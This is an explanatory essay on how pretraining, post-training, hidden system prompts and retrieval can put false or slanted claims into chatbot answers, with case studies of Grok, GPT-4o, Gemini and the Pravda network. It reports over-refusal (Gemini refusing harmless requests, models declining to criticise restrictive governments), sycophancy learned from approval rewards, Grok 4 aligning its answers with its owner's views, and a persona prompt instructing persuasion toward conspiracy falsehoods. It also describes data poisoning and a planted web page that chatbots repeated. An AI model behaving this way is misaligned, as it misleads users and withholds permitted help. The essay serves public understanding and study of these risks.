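# Whether choices in AI training and prompting can spread disinformation

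## How a chatbot's answers are shaped, and what counts as disinformation

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok is a service that runs on a language model, a program trained to continue text. The company that develops the model decides which texts it learns from and which kinds of answers score well in training. Both the developer and an operator (a business or person who builds a service on someone else's model) can also write instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Users see little of these choices and instructions.

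Many people fear that choices in AI training and prompting could put false or slanted claims in front of a very large public. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025, and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit them all. Whether a false answer counts as disinformation normally depends on whether someone meant to mislead, and many people influence what a chatbot tells its users.

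### Four places where the answer can change

Suppose a user asks "Who started this war?" about a border war between two invented countries, Arland and Belmark. Pretraining is the earliest influence on the reply. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge collection of documents. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power, according to *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The team's largest model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage. If most of the documents about the war blame Belmark, a model trained on them will tend to blame Belmark too, unless something later corrects it.

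The developer picks the training documents and may also generate some by machine, as the K2 Team did with roughly 10 trillion tokens. But much of the training text comes from websites run by newspapers, ministries and anonymous bloggers. An outsider can therefore try data poisoning, which means trying to change a model by placing texts where its developer will probably collect them for training.

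Changes to pretraining are slow to make and have lasting effects. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI needed about 47 days to pretrain a mid-sized model on up to 1,024 specialised chips, not counting the research into how to train it. Every later stage builds on the pretrained model. Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that no prompt can fully compensate for training texts that underrepresent certain perspectives. Users usually can't inspect those texts, because developers rarely release them. Olmo 3 is an exception, because its makers published all of its training data, and outsiders can trace the model's reasoning back to that data.

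A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a better one and gives the developer another chance to shape its answer about Arland and Belmark. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. OpenAI then gives the model prompts, scores its answers with reward signals, and updates it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Example answers that set out both governments' accounts would teach the model to do the same. A reward signal that tracks users' approval might instead push it towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it would then blame whichever country the user wanted to blame.

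Post-training needs far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 180 gigabytes, compared with 23.7 terabytes for the first stage of pretraining, or roughly 1 part in 130. Post-training is also quicker, taking about nine days for Olmo 3 and 13.3 days for the largest K2-Horizon model. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT‑4o model in about a year, each with new post-training. Such a change lasts until the next update and reaches every service that runs the updated model. Users may never hear of it. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update because it expected the difference to be subtle, but the update made GPT‑4o flatter people and validate their doubts and anger.

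The system prompt is text that a developer or operator places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. One line in it ("describe the war as Arland's border security operation") could colour every reply that the service gives on the subject. A system prompt can be changed faster than the model. When OpenAI decided to undo the April update, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, while putting the earlier model back took around 24 hours from the Monday. A system prompt leaves the model itself as it was, so the effect ends when someone deletes the line. The prompt stays hidden unless the company publishes it or users coax it out of the chatbot. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that this happened with Grok, and that its developer, xAI, withdrew one employee's instruction after users noticed it.

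If the war broke out last month, the training texts don't cover it, so the chatbot depends on retrieval, which means looking up web pages or documents while answering and drawing on them. The developer chooses the search tool and can favour or exclude sources, and an operator can attach its own documents. But anyone with a website can also supply a page, and influencing answers this way may take little effort. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, posted an article on his personal site that ranked technology journalists by their hot-dog eating and put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had invented. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

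Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that the trick did not work on Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Hot-dog eating among journalists was also a very easy target, since presumably no other page contradicted Germain's. A planted page about a real war would have to compete with thousands of others. Its influence would end once the page disappeared or the search tool stopped finding it. Retrieval is the easiest of these influences for a user to check if the chatbot shows its sources, but Google's Gemini showed none for Germain's claim.

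### False, misleading and slanted answers

Misinformation, in its broad sense, covers false or misleading claims whatever the intention behind them. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), a survey of 409 laws and policies on harmful online information, instead limits "misinformation" to claims that people share without malicious intent, a distinction that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan made prominent in 2017. The broad sense is more useful for chatbots because it lets a tester call an answer misinformation before anyone knows how the answer came about.

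Slant is a consistent lean in emphasis, selection or tone, and a slanted answer may contain no false statements. Suppose Arland massed troops on its border with Belmark for two months, bombed Belmark's airfields on 2 March and invaded on 4 March. Asked who started the war, a chatbot might reply: "On 3 March, Belmark's artillery shelled two towns in Arland, killing eleven civilians. Arland's army crossed the border the next morning. Its government said the operation would protect residents from further attacks." Each sentence is true, but most readers would conclude that Belmark started the war, because the reply leaves out the bombing and the two months of preparation.

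One such reply might just be a clumsy summary, since any short answer leaves things out. If reply after reply leaves out the same side's acts, the replies are slanted, and they can be disinformation if somebody arranged the omissions. Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, a philosophical study of the concept, calls cases like this "true disinformation". One of his examples is a television commercial that compared Black Flag roach killer with a rival brand. The commercial showed nothing literally false, but its makers had used roaches from a strain resistant to the rival's type of poison. Fallis also counts political spin, which picks out only certain facts, as true disinformation.

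### Whose intention?

For Fallis, misleading information is disinformation when it is no accident that people are misled. The *Chicago Tribune*'s headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" was false and probably convinced many readers, but the editors had made an honest mistake. When a newspaper misleads its readers, one can at least ask the editors how it happened.

Now suppose the chatbot replies, "Belmark invaded Arland," which is plainly false. The same reply could have several causes. The developer may have rewarded that version of events in training. An operator, perhaps a broadcaster loyal to Arland's government, may have written it into the system prompt. A third party may have planted pages for the model to learn from or look up. The user may have asked for propaganda to post elsewhere. Or the model may have garbled two conflicting accounts without anyone intending the falsehood.

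Fallis argues that a press secretary who innocently repeats a boss's falsehood still spreads disinformation, because the boss intends people to believe it. A chatbot can play the press secretary's role, in which case we have to look for an intention in whoever plays the boss's, and that may be more than one party. Germani and Spitale spread responsibility for an output across developers, institutions, users and society at large, and insist that sharing responsibility does not dilute it. *Information hazards as activity and content* calls the wider confusion over where intention belongs in these definitions the "placement problem". It recommends diligence before anyone alleges intent, since the accusation carries moral and probably legal stakes.

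Philosophers disagree about whether content can be disinformation when nobody meant to mislead. In *Knowledge and disinformation*, Mona Simion argues that content is disinformation if, in normal conditions, it reduces an audience's justified confidence in something true, even if the content is accurate and nobody intends it to mislead. A chatbot's accidental falsehood easily meets that standard. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami, in *Disinformation as weaponised ignorance*, object that accurate vaccine advice would also meet it wherever the advice leaves sceptical parents more convinced that vaccines cause autism. They instead treat a language model's stand-alone falsehoods as "epistemic pollution", which becomes disinformation only within a human practice that exploits the ignorance it creates.

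Commercial incentives are a harder case. Fallis allows that a falsehood can have the function of misleading without anyone intending it, as long as the source systematically benefits. His example is websites that gain readers from conspiracy theories, which their promoters often believe. A developer that keeps more subscribers because its model tells them agreeable falsehoods seems similar. Rambod and colleagues would probably disagree, because they do not count a general aim such as engagement as a misleading function.

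Fallis adds that a source who sees people being misled and could correct them, but doesn't, can no longer call it an accident. The same seems true of a chatbot developer who learns that a planted falsehood keeps appearing in the chatbot's answers and chooses not to remove it, despite being able to. Otherwise, the ordinary sense of "disinformation", which requires a person with a purpose behind the claim, is a safer basis for an accusation, and other false claims can be called "misinformation".

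### Steering and plain error

Steering means changing what a model says on a subject through data, reward signals or instructions. It is not inherently sinister. OpenAI used the same verb for its efforts to rid GPT‑4o of sycophancy. Steering differs from plain error, which nobody chooses. For example, a model can make up a treaty between Arland and Belmark or get the date of the invasion wrong. Researchers call this hallucination or confabulation.

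It can be impossible to tell from a single answer whether a system is being deceitful or only appears to be. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. One coin flip determines whether a system says it trades on insider information, and another determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the output looks like a confession of planned deceit, even though it results only from two coin flips. To show deceit, a researcher therefore has to show the mechanism that produced the output.

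The scoring rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) are similarly cautious. They exclude ordinary mistakes and openly argued opinions, and they treat a contradiction alone as too little evidence of deception. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Following an approach from the study of animals, it defines deception as a misrepresentation that can lead the recipient to act in some way, typically to the deceiver's benefit. All three works concern deceit by the model itself rather than by the people who steer it, but the same caution about evidence applies to those people.

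Repetition helps to separate the two. If a tester asks about the war a hundred times in different words, plain errors should mostly scatter, with some favouring Arland and some Belmark. But errors can also favour one side consistently. If Arland's newspapers publish ten times as much as Belmark's, a model may absorb Arland's version although nobody decided that it should.

### What a claim of systematic disinformation must show

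To show that a chatbot systematically spreads disinformation, an accuser therefore has to identify a choice that causes the falsehoods, not just collect examples of them. The clearest evidence comes from changing one thing at a time, such as removing the line from the system prompt and checking whether the same model, asked the same question, still blames Belmark. Outsiders can seldom run the equivalent test on pretraining, because it requires training a model again. Strictly, the accuser must also show that whoever made the choice wanted to mislead people, or at least knew that people were being misled and let it continue. Without that, the charge is one of systematic misinformation, which may do just as much harm.

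The falsehoods also need to favour the same party across many wordings of the question and on different days, and more strongly than random variation in ordinary mistakes would explain.

Finally, these choices differ in how many people they reach. Germain's page plainly caused the answers about hot dogs, and they said what he intended, but very few people can have had any reason to ask. A change to ChatGPT's default settings can affect far more people. OpenAI rolled out the sycophantic update of April 2025 over a Thursday and Friday, when 500 million people were using the service every week.

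## The main views of the danger

People who fear that chatbots will spread disinformation disagree about who would be behind it. Some suspect the companies that own the chatbots. Others suspect whoever publishes the text that models learn from, and still others think training can produce misleading answers without anyone intending it. Sceptics doubt that such answers have much effect. Another group thinks the companies' own safeguards slant the answers.

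### Owners can steer

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Two days later Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, wrote about the incident in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. She argued that a chatbot's answers reflect the values, incentives and editorial judgments of its makers, and that this gives them a powerful means of influence.

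The worry rests on premises that few people dispute. A small number of companies run the chatbots that most people use, and many people rely on them to learn about the world. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users said they searched for information with them. A company can try to change what its chatbot tells users by editing a hidden instruction, which takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Owners also have political opinions, or governments they want to please. So an owner who wanted to slant the answers on some subject would have the means, and most users would be unlikely to find out.

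Newspaper owners have always been able to spread disinformation too, but everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, so rivals and critics can read it. A chatbot's conversations are private and its wording varies from user to user, so no outsider can see everything it has told people about a war, for example.

DiResta thinks every chatbot has values, so she does not ask for one without them. She objects when owners hide the values they have chosen or change them on a whim. Her remedies are all forms of disclosure. Companies would publish their system prompts with a history of changes, keep audit trails for outputs, and say when they had adjusted a model by hand because of a news story, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision.

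Owners can steer a model without deliberately trying to. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's home region affects which training texts it chooses, which languages it supports and how it moderates answers. The Russian model YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so its training data probably contains a larger share of Russian text than that of a model supporting many languages. According to the paper, though, it is hard for people outside the company to tell these influences apart.

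A government can also steer models through the companies that own them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. The paper distinguishes this from the biases that models pick up from society at large, because the state orders the omission and companies carry it out. Such an order applies to every developer in the country, so users can't avoid it by switching to a domestic competitor.

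The argument shows that owners have an opportunity, but not how often they take it. The known incidents are a poor guide to that. People noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa because they appeared in replies about a baseball player's salary and a video of a kitten. An instruction that altered only the answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. Many skilful attempts may have gone unnoticed, or the public incidents may be nearly all there have been.

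### Whoever controls the supply of text can steer

Hannah Waight and her fellow social scientists think that episodes involving Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek have pushed the debate towards who owns and trains language models ("LLMs"), leaving out another powerful influence. A government can influence a foreign company's model without owning it, regulating it or even contacting the company. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, summarises their 2026 study in *Nature* of how state media gets into the models.

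A government that forbids its press to criticise it reduces the amount of criticism in the country's language. It also supplies its own version of events, often for free, and newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repeat the official phrasing. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart describes how this repetition continues until the phrasing "looks like part of the broader information environment". A developer who excluded the state news agency's website would therefore still collect many of its sentences from elsewhere. A model trained on this text gives answers that resemble it.

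Waight and her colleagues worry most that a chatbot's answer doesn't show where a claim came from. Someone who reads on the website of Arland's defence ministry that Belmark started the war can allow for the ministry's interest in saying so. If a chatbot repeats the sentence without naming the ministry, the user may take it for a conclusion drawn from many sources. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes the *Nature* article's comparison with laundering, in which government-manipulated content becomes "ostensibly objective text".

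This can happen without a government thinking about AI. Waight and colleagues say they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, though they expect governments to start, if they haven't already. A censor may have wanted only to mislead the country's own citizens, in which case the original article would be disinformation and its reappearance in an American chatbot's answer would be a side effect.

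McKenzie Sadeghi, the editor for AI and foreign influence at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, argued in Lawfare that what AI systems absorb and repeat is a greater threat than what they create. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) accuse a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda of deliberately publishing false claims to change chatbots' answers. This is a form of data poisoning, although the pages can also influence a chatbot through retrieval. Many people call it "LLM grooming", a term that DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) credits to the American Sunlight Project, a group that campaigns against disinformation. DFRLab, a research group that investigates influence campaigns, thinks the Pravda network is "almost certainly" meant to shape certain models' output.

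Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that foreign propaganda reaches the most people when it travels through channels they already trust. In 2016 Russia used a false persona to place articles on independent news sites. In 2020 it recruited freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for, and in 2024 it paid popular American influencers. Brandt sees chatbots as the newest such channel and says they give a false claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

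Brandt's example is a fake video from October 2026 that accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to a Russian group, Storm-1516. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited pages that did not mention the matter, so users cannot always judge where a claim came from by its listed sources. Brandt grants that Storm-1516 may not have been aiming at chatbots and may just have benefited from them, but the group's intent made no difference to voters who asked about Talarico that morning.

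### Nobody has to intend it

Even when the owner is honest and nobody has planted anything, a model could learn to mislead people if misleading answers score better in training. A chatbot developer may reward answers that users approve of, a shop may reward advertisements that get clicks, and a political campaign may reward messages that win votes. These rewards all depend on how people react, and people often can't tell a true answer from a false one.

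An invented example shows how this could work. Users approve of a careful answer, one that admits what is uncertain, 60 percent of the time. They approve of a confident but false answer 70 percent of the time if they don't notice the falsehood, and 10 percent of the time if they do. If one user in ten notices, the false answer gets an average approval of 64 percent, and training that rewards approval will favour it over the careful one, even if nobody at the company prefers the false answer or has read it. If one in four notices, its approval falls to 55 percent and training will favour the careful answer. The two answers get equal approval when one user in six notices.

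The danger depends largely on how often people notice a falsehood before they rate the answer. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up a few seconds after reading about Arland's history has probably not checked anything, while a programmer whose code fails to run finds out at once. The problem is therefore probably worse on subjects such as politics and history, where the user may never learn that the answer was wrong.

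*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a related argument about populations of people and machines. People treat fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker is reliable, and some human speakers have always exploited this. Chatbots can produce fluent, confident falsehoods very easily, and they have little reputation to lose. The paper suggests that this could favour speakers, human or artificial, who put persuasive wording ahead of the work of checking their claims. It leaves open when this would happen, but lists incentives and how long people wait for feedback among the conditions that might matter.

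OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is the best-known example of a developer producing a behaviour it didn't want. Such behaviour would be harder to fix if it also made the developer money.

An argument from incentives predicts that a model rewarded for approval would tell each side's supporters something different, whereas a propagandist wants every user to believe the same falsehood. An investigator who looked only for answers that favour one side would therefore miss the problem.

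### The fear is overstated

The standard argument against alarm, made by Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) in *Misinformation reloaded?*, predates most of these worries. They responded to predictions that generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound, would flood the world with falsehoods. They considered whether it might do so by making misinformation more plentiful, more convincing or better tailored to each reader.

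They respond to the concern about quantity by arguing that false content was never scarce. More of it would matter only if people wanted misinformation and couldn't find enough, but plenty is already available for free, and the average internet user consumes very little. A small, very active minority consumes most of it. These people tend to distrust institutions or to be strongly partisan, and they go looking for it. AI does not make them want more misinformation, nor does it give anyone more time to read.

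On quality, Simon and colleagues observe that forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often don't use it, because a real photograph with a false caption is enough to mislead people. Better tools also help honest journalists. Because people see much more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable content before misinformation benefited more. On tailoring, they argue that a propagandist's main expense is reaching people, not writing the messages, and that targeted political messages have small effects anyway.

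Skeptics also think the fear is so common because people tend to believe others are more gullible than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. If nearly everyone makes this mistake, they will overestimate what propaganda can do.

These are good arguments against the fear of a flood of misinformation, but they apply less directly to chatbots that give false answers. The demand argument concerns people who look for misinformation, whereas someone who asks a chatbot who started a war usually wants the truth and can still get a falsehood. Simon and colleagues set aside chatbots' own mistakes in 2023, partly because the models were changing so fast, though they saw no clear way such mistakes would pose a significant risk to society.

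Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't panic yet*, returned to the subject after the 2024 elections, this time discussing chatbots as sources of information. They give several reasons for calm. Friends and relatives also say false things confidently, and people cope by checking claims against what they already know and whom they trust. Developers can reduce the risk by linking to sources or by refusing to answer certain election questions. People also hear about politics from many places, so one chatbot rarely determines what they believe. For users who grow attached to a chatbot, Simon and Altay cite research on couples, which offers little evidence that people change their politics much to match a romantic partner's. They see no good reason to expect a chatbot to have more influence.

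They concede that they can't rule out AI companies steering their systems to please politicians or for their own political reasons. They expect that people would notice "all but the subtlest attempts" and that a backlash would follow. That is reassuring about incidents like Grok's, but not about subtle, competent steering. They also concede that it remains to be seen whether efforts to curb sycophancy will prevail over the commercial pressure to make chatbots more engaging.

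One of Simon and Altay's supporting facts is probably out of date. They cite a 2024 survey in which only 7 percent of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. The Pew figures that McQue cites imply that about a fifth of American adults now search for information with chatbots. The two numbers measure different things, and many of those searches must be unrelated to politics. Still, an argument that relies on low use gets weaker as use grows, as Simon and Altay partly anticipate. They also limit their claims to broadly democratic countries, where people can usually turn to a free press.

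Other sceptics question the audits behind the warnings. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring scheme, and for counting answers that repeated a false claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their alternative explanation for the Kremlin-linked pages that chatbots sometimes cite is the "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly poor ones. A user receives disinformation this way only if the question is very specific, the topic is poorly covered and the chatbot's safeguards fail, and most users will rarely meet all three conditions.

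Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would lead chatbots to cite propaganda on many kinds of question, whereas data voids would do so only on obscure ones. That test isn't decisive, because a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to publish on obscure topics, where nobody else has. They concede that someone may create a data void on purpose. They argue more persuasively that exaggerating the threat is harmful. Kremlin campaigns overstate their own influence to justify their budgets, and panic about disinformation can make people distrust accurate news and support repressive laws.

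Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, object mainly that earlier audits were too small. They argue that finding a few models that repeat propaganda in answer to a few questions doesn't establish how often this happens in general, particularly if the auditor doesn't explain how they chose the questions. They want larger audits, repeated often because both the propaganda and the models keep changing.

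### The safeguards are the distortion

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope. DiResta recounts that even users who specifically asked for white Founding Fathers or male popes got diverse ones, which suggested that something in the system was overriding their requests. Google had apparently been trying to avoid the opposite fault, such as showing only men when a user asks for pictures of lawyers.

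Google paused the feature and apologised. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google, thought this was more than a mistake. He said he was glad that Google had "overplayed their hand", because the pictures had exposed what he called Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming".

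To people who share Musk's suspicion, Gemini's pictures revealed choices that users normally don't see. A company that tunes a model to be fair or safe has to decide which groups to show, which opinions are hateful and which requests are too dangerous to answer. People disagree about these things along political lines. If the staff who decide them mostly share one outlook, the model will tend to reflect it, and every user will get the result. Because the company calls this work safety, users may mistake a political judgment for a technical precaution.

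Matthew Burtell of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, thinks AI may change people's beliefs about policy because "AI is persuasive and it also leans left" (Macias, 2026, *The AI you use every day is biased*). His institute wants companies to disclose how they design their systems and which values they prioritise. DiResta, writing largely about Musk's own chatbot, asks for much the same disclosure.

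Another version of the argument doesn't depend on left and right. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested models from four American developers. The models were more likely to refuse requests to criticise a government if that government restricted political speech. Even if nobody intended to protect autocrats, a model that refuses such requests wherever criticism is legally risky will in effect extend those governments' speech restrictions to users abroad.

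Google's explanation supports part of this case, since the company admitted that its own tuning had caused the false pictures. It doesn't establish that Google wanted to mislead anyone. The argument made by critics of safeguards is strongest for the Founding Fathers, because those requests have a historical answer that the tuning got wrong. The critics need a further argument about the lawyers, because a request for "a lawyer" doesn't specify anyone. It also isn't obvious what Google should have done in that case, since leaving the model to show only men would have given a false impression of the profession.

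### Which views fit together

The three accounts of how chatbots could come to mislead people are compatible. Training texts, rewards and a hidden instruction could all push a chatbot's answer about Arland in the same direction, and it would then be hard to tell how much each had contributed.

Sceptics can also accept all of these mechanisms. They mostly disagree about how large the effects are, and Simon and Altay explicitly allow for steering by companies. Alyukov and colleagues contradict NewsGuard about grooming, but they do not dispute that a model's answers suffer when good sources are scarce. Waight and colleagues make a similar claim about countries where the government has silenced its critics.

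Some critics think both that the fear is overstated and that the safeguards do harm. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who writes for the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, argues that the evidence did not support the fears about AI in the 2024 elections, and he worries that the remedies may limit expression. But some complaints about safeguards assume that chatbots can change people's minds. Burtell, for example, thinks that left-leaning answers matter because chatbots persuade people. Anyone who agrees with him can't consistently dismiss Russian propaganda in chatbots because people are hard to persuade.

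Critics of safeguards and critics of owners describe nearly the same mechanism, in which a company makes a hidden choice that affects millions of people. They disagree about which choices are objectionable. DiResta treats Gemini and Grok as examples of the same problem, whereas Musk attacked Google's steering and runs the company behind Grok, which later became one of DiResta's examples.

These views conflict more over remedies than over diagnoses. Hendrix quotes the *Nature* article's advice that developers should pay closer attention to what goes into their training data. To follow it, a developer would have to decide which outlets are too close to a government to use, and would probably do so in private. People who fear owners would want to see the list of excluded outlets, and people who distrust safeguards would want to know who wrote it. Similarly, to correct a model that flatters its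 users, a developer has to decide which of their beliefs it should contradict.

### Where they part

Most of the disagreement comes down to these questions:

1. How far can a hidden instruction change a chatbot's answers? The fear of owners assumes that a line or two works reliably and leaves no obvious trace. If models often ignore such lines, or apply them so crudely that everybody notices, owners have less power than it seems.
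2. Can the supply of text put a lasting slant or falsehood into a model? This depends on how much text it takes, and on whether later training removes the effect.
3. Do rewards for approval, clicks or votes really produce falsehoods that nobody asked for? If they do, honest owners and clean data are not enough.
4. How often do chatbots repeat propaganda to people who ask ordinary questions? NewsGuard and its critics disagree about this, and much of their disagreement is about which questions count as ordinary.
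5. Do slanted answers change what people believe? Burtell and Brandt both need the answer to be yes, although they worry about different politics. Simon and his colleagues expect the effects to be small.
6. Is there a neutral setting, and if there isn't, who may choose? More data alone won't settle this, because people can agree on every fact about Gemini's pictures of lawyers and still want different pictures.
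7. Can outsiders detect steering? Simon and Altay expect exposure and backlash to restrain the companies, and that restraint is only as good as outsiders' ability to notice.

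## How far hidden instructions change what a chatbot says

A system prompt can change a chatbot's answers because developers train their models to obey it. In post-training, the model learns whose instructions to follow when instructions conflict. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's published ranking, in which the company's own instructions come first, the operator's second and the user's last. If the operator of a cookery service writes "provide healthy recipes" in the system prompt and a user asks what to cook, the user gets a healthy recipe and may never learn that the operator asked for one.

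A system prompt changes a chatbot's answers without changing the model, so two services that run the same model can give opposite answers. Changing the model takes more work. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge and suggested spending ten dollars on driving across it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains that Anthropic had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplify them. Anyone who can edit a system prompt can get a cruder version of this effect by adding a sentence.

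Much of what companies write in system prompts is harmless. Drew Breunig, who writes about AI, found many small fixes in Claude's 17,000-word prompt. One was a statement that Donald Trump was president, which the model couldn't have learnt from training texts that ended in October 2024. But a prompt can also include instructions on when the model may disregard the user. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces xAI's prompt for Grok 4. If a user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok could "ignore those user-imposed restrictions" and look for a non-partisan viewpoint.

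Operators normally can't read the developer's instructions, and users can't read the developer's or the operator's. Some companies also instruct the model to keep its instructions confidential. Asking the chatbot about its instructions doesn't help much, because it may make up an answer.

Models don't follow every instruction, however. Earlier research that Neumann and colleagues cite found that they struggle with complicated constraints, particularly in long conversations.

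### Grok's instructions and xAI's explanations

Grok is the best-known case of political changes to a system prompt. People on X, Musk's social network, often publicly ask it to settle their arguments, so other users can see when its answers change.

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let them read, telling the chatbot to ignore all sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" for adding the line without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out.

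The change of 14 May 2025 was much more conspicuous, as it led Grok to make the remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours. Musk often shares claims that white South Africans suffer disproportionate violence. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m., which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". As Platformer notes, the company didn't say who. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

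Grok's replies that day were off topic, but they did not simply assert that the claim was true. The reply about a baseball player's salary called the claim "highly debated", then brought up high murder rates reported by AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group.

The changes of July 2025 began after a user on X objected in June to Grok's statement that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) gives the fuller, milder wording in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. In that version, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from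 politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them.

Within days Grok was posting antisemitic comments, calling itself "MechaHitler" and praising Hitler's leadership. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction. On 11 July it told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. Neither reported line is a request to praise Hitler. If the wording did cause the posts, as xAI's decision to withdraw it suggests, a short, general instruction had effects far beyond its literal meaning.

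That same month, users discovered that xAI's new model, Grok 4, often looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or immigration. When one user asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, its log showed that it searched Musk's posts for mentions of Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It did no such search when asked about the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that nothing in the system prompt told Grok 4 to do this. For contentious topics, the prompt called for sources representing all parties.

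The programmer Simon Willison reproduces xAI's explanation of why its model searched for Musk's views in *xAI* (2025). According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but was made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said and aligned itself with that. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" and said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. A check of the earlier prompt for bias would have found no instruction to consult Musk.

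According to the same statement, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. The meme came from Grok's own earlier posts.

Musk has also publicly promised to change particular answers. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a concern of his own (WBUR, 2025). 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes an instruction that went further. In its prompt for a conspiracy theorist, one of several characters Grok can play, xAI explicitly told Grok to convince users that theories such as one about "a secret global cabal" are true. Users who choose that character presumably expect conspiracy theories, but xAI still instructed Grok to persuade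 them of falsehoods.

xAI could blame the February and May incidents on someone who had bypassed its procedures. It can't say the same of the "politically incorrect" instruction, because the company restored it after the scandal.

### The New York Times replays the old prompts

We can't tell from these incidents how much the system prompt alone changed Grok's answers, since xAI may have altered the model in the same weeks. The New York Times tried to isolate the prompt's effect in September 2025. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, which lets developers use a model in their own software. They attached the system prompts that xAI had used on various dates. They examined thousands of answers, so a few odd replies are unlikely to explain the results.

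By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on the government and the economy. FlowingData, a site about statistics, quotes the finding that the answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That leaves at most about half a dozen questions on which the answers did not move.

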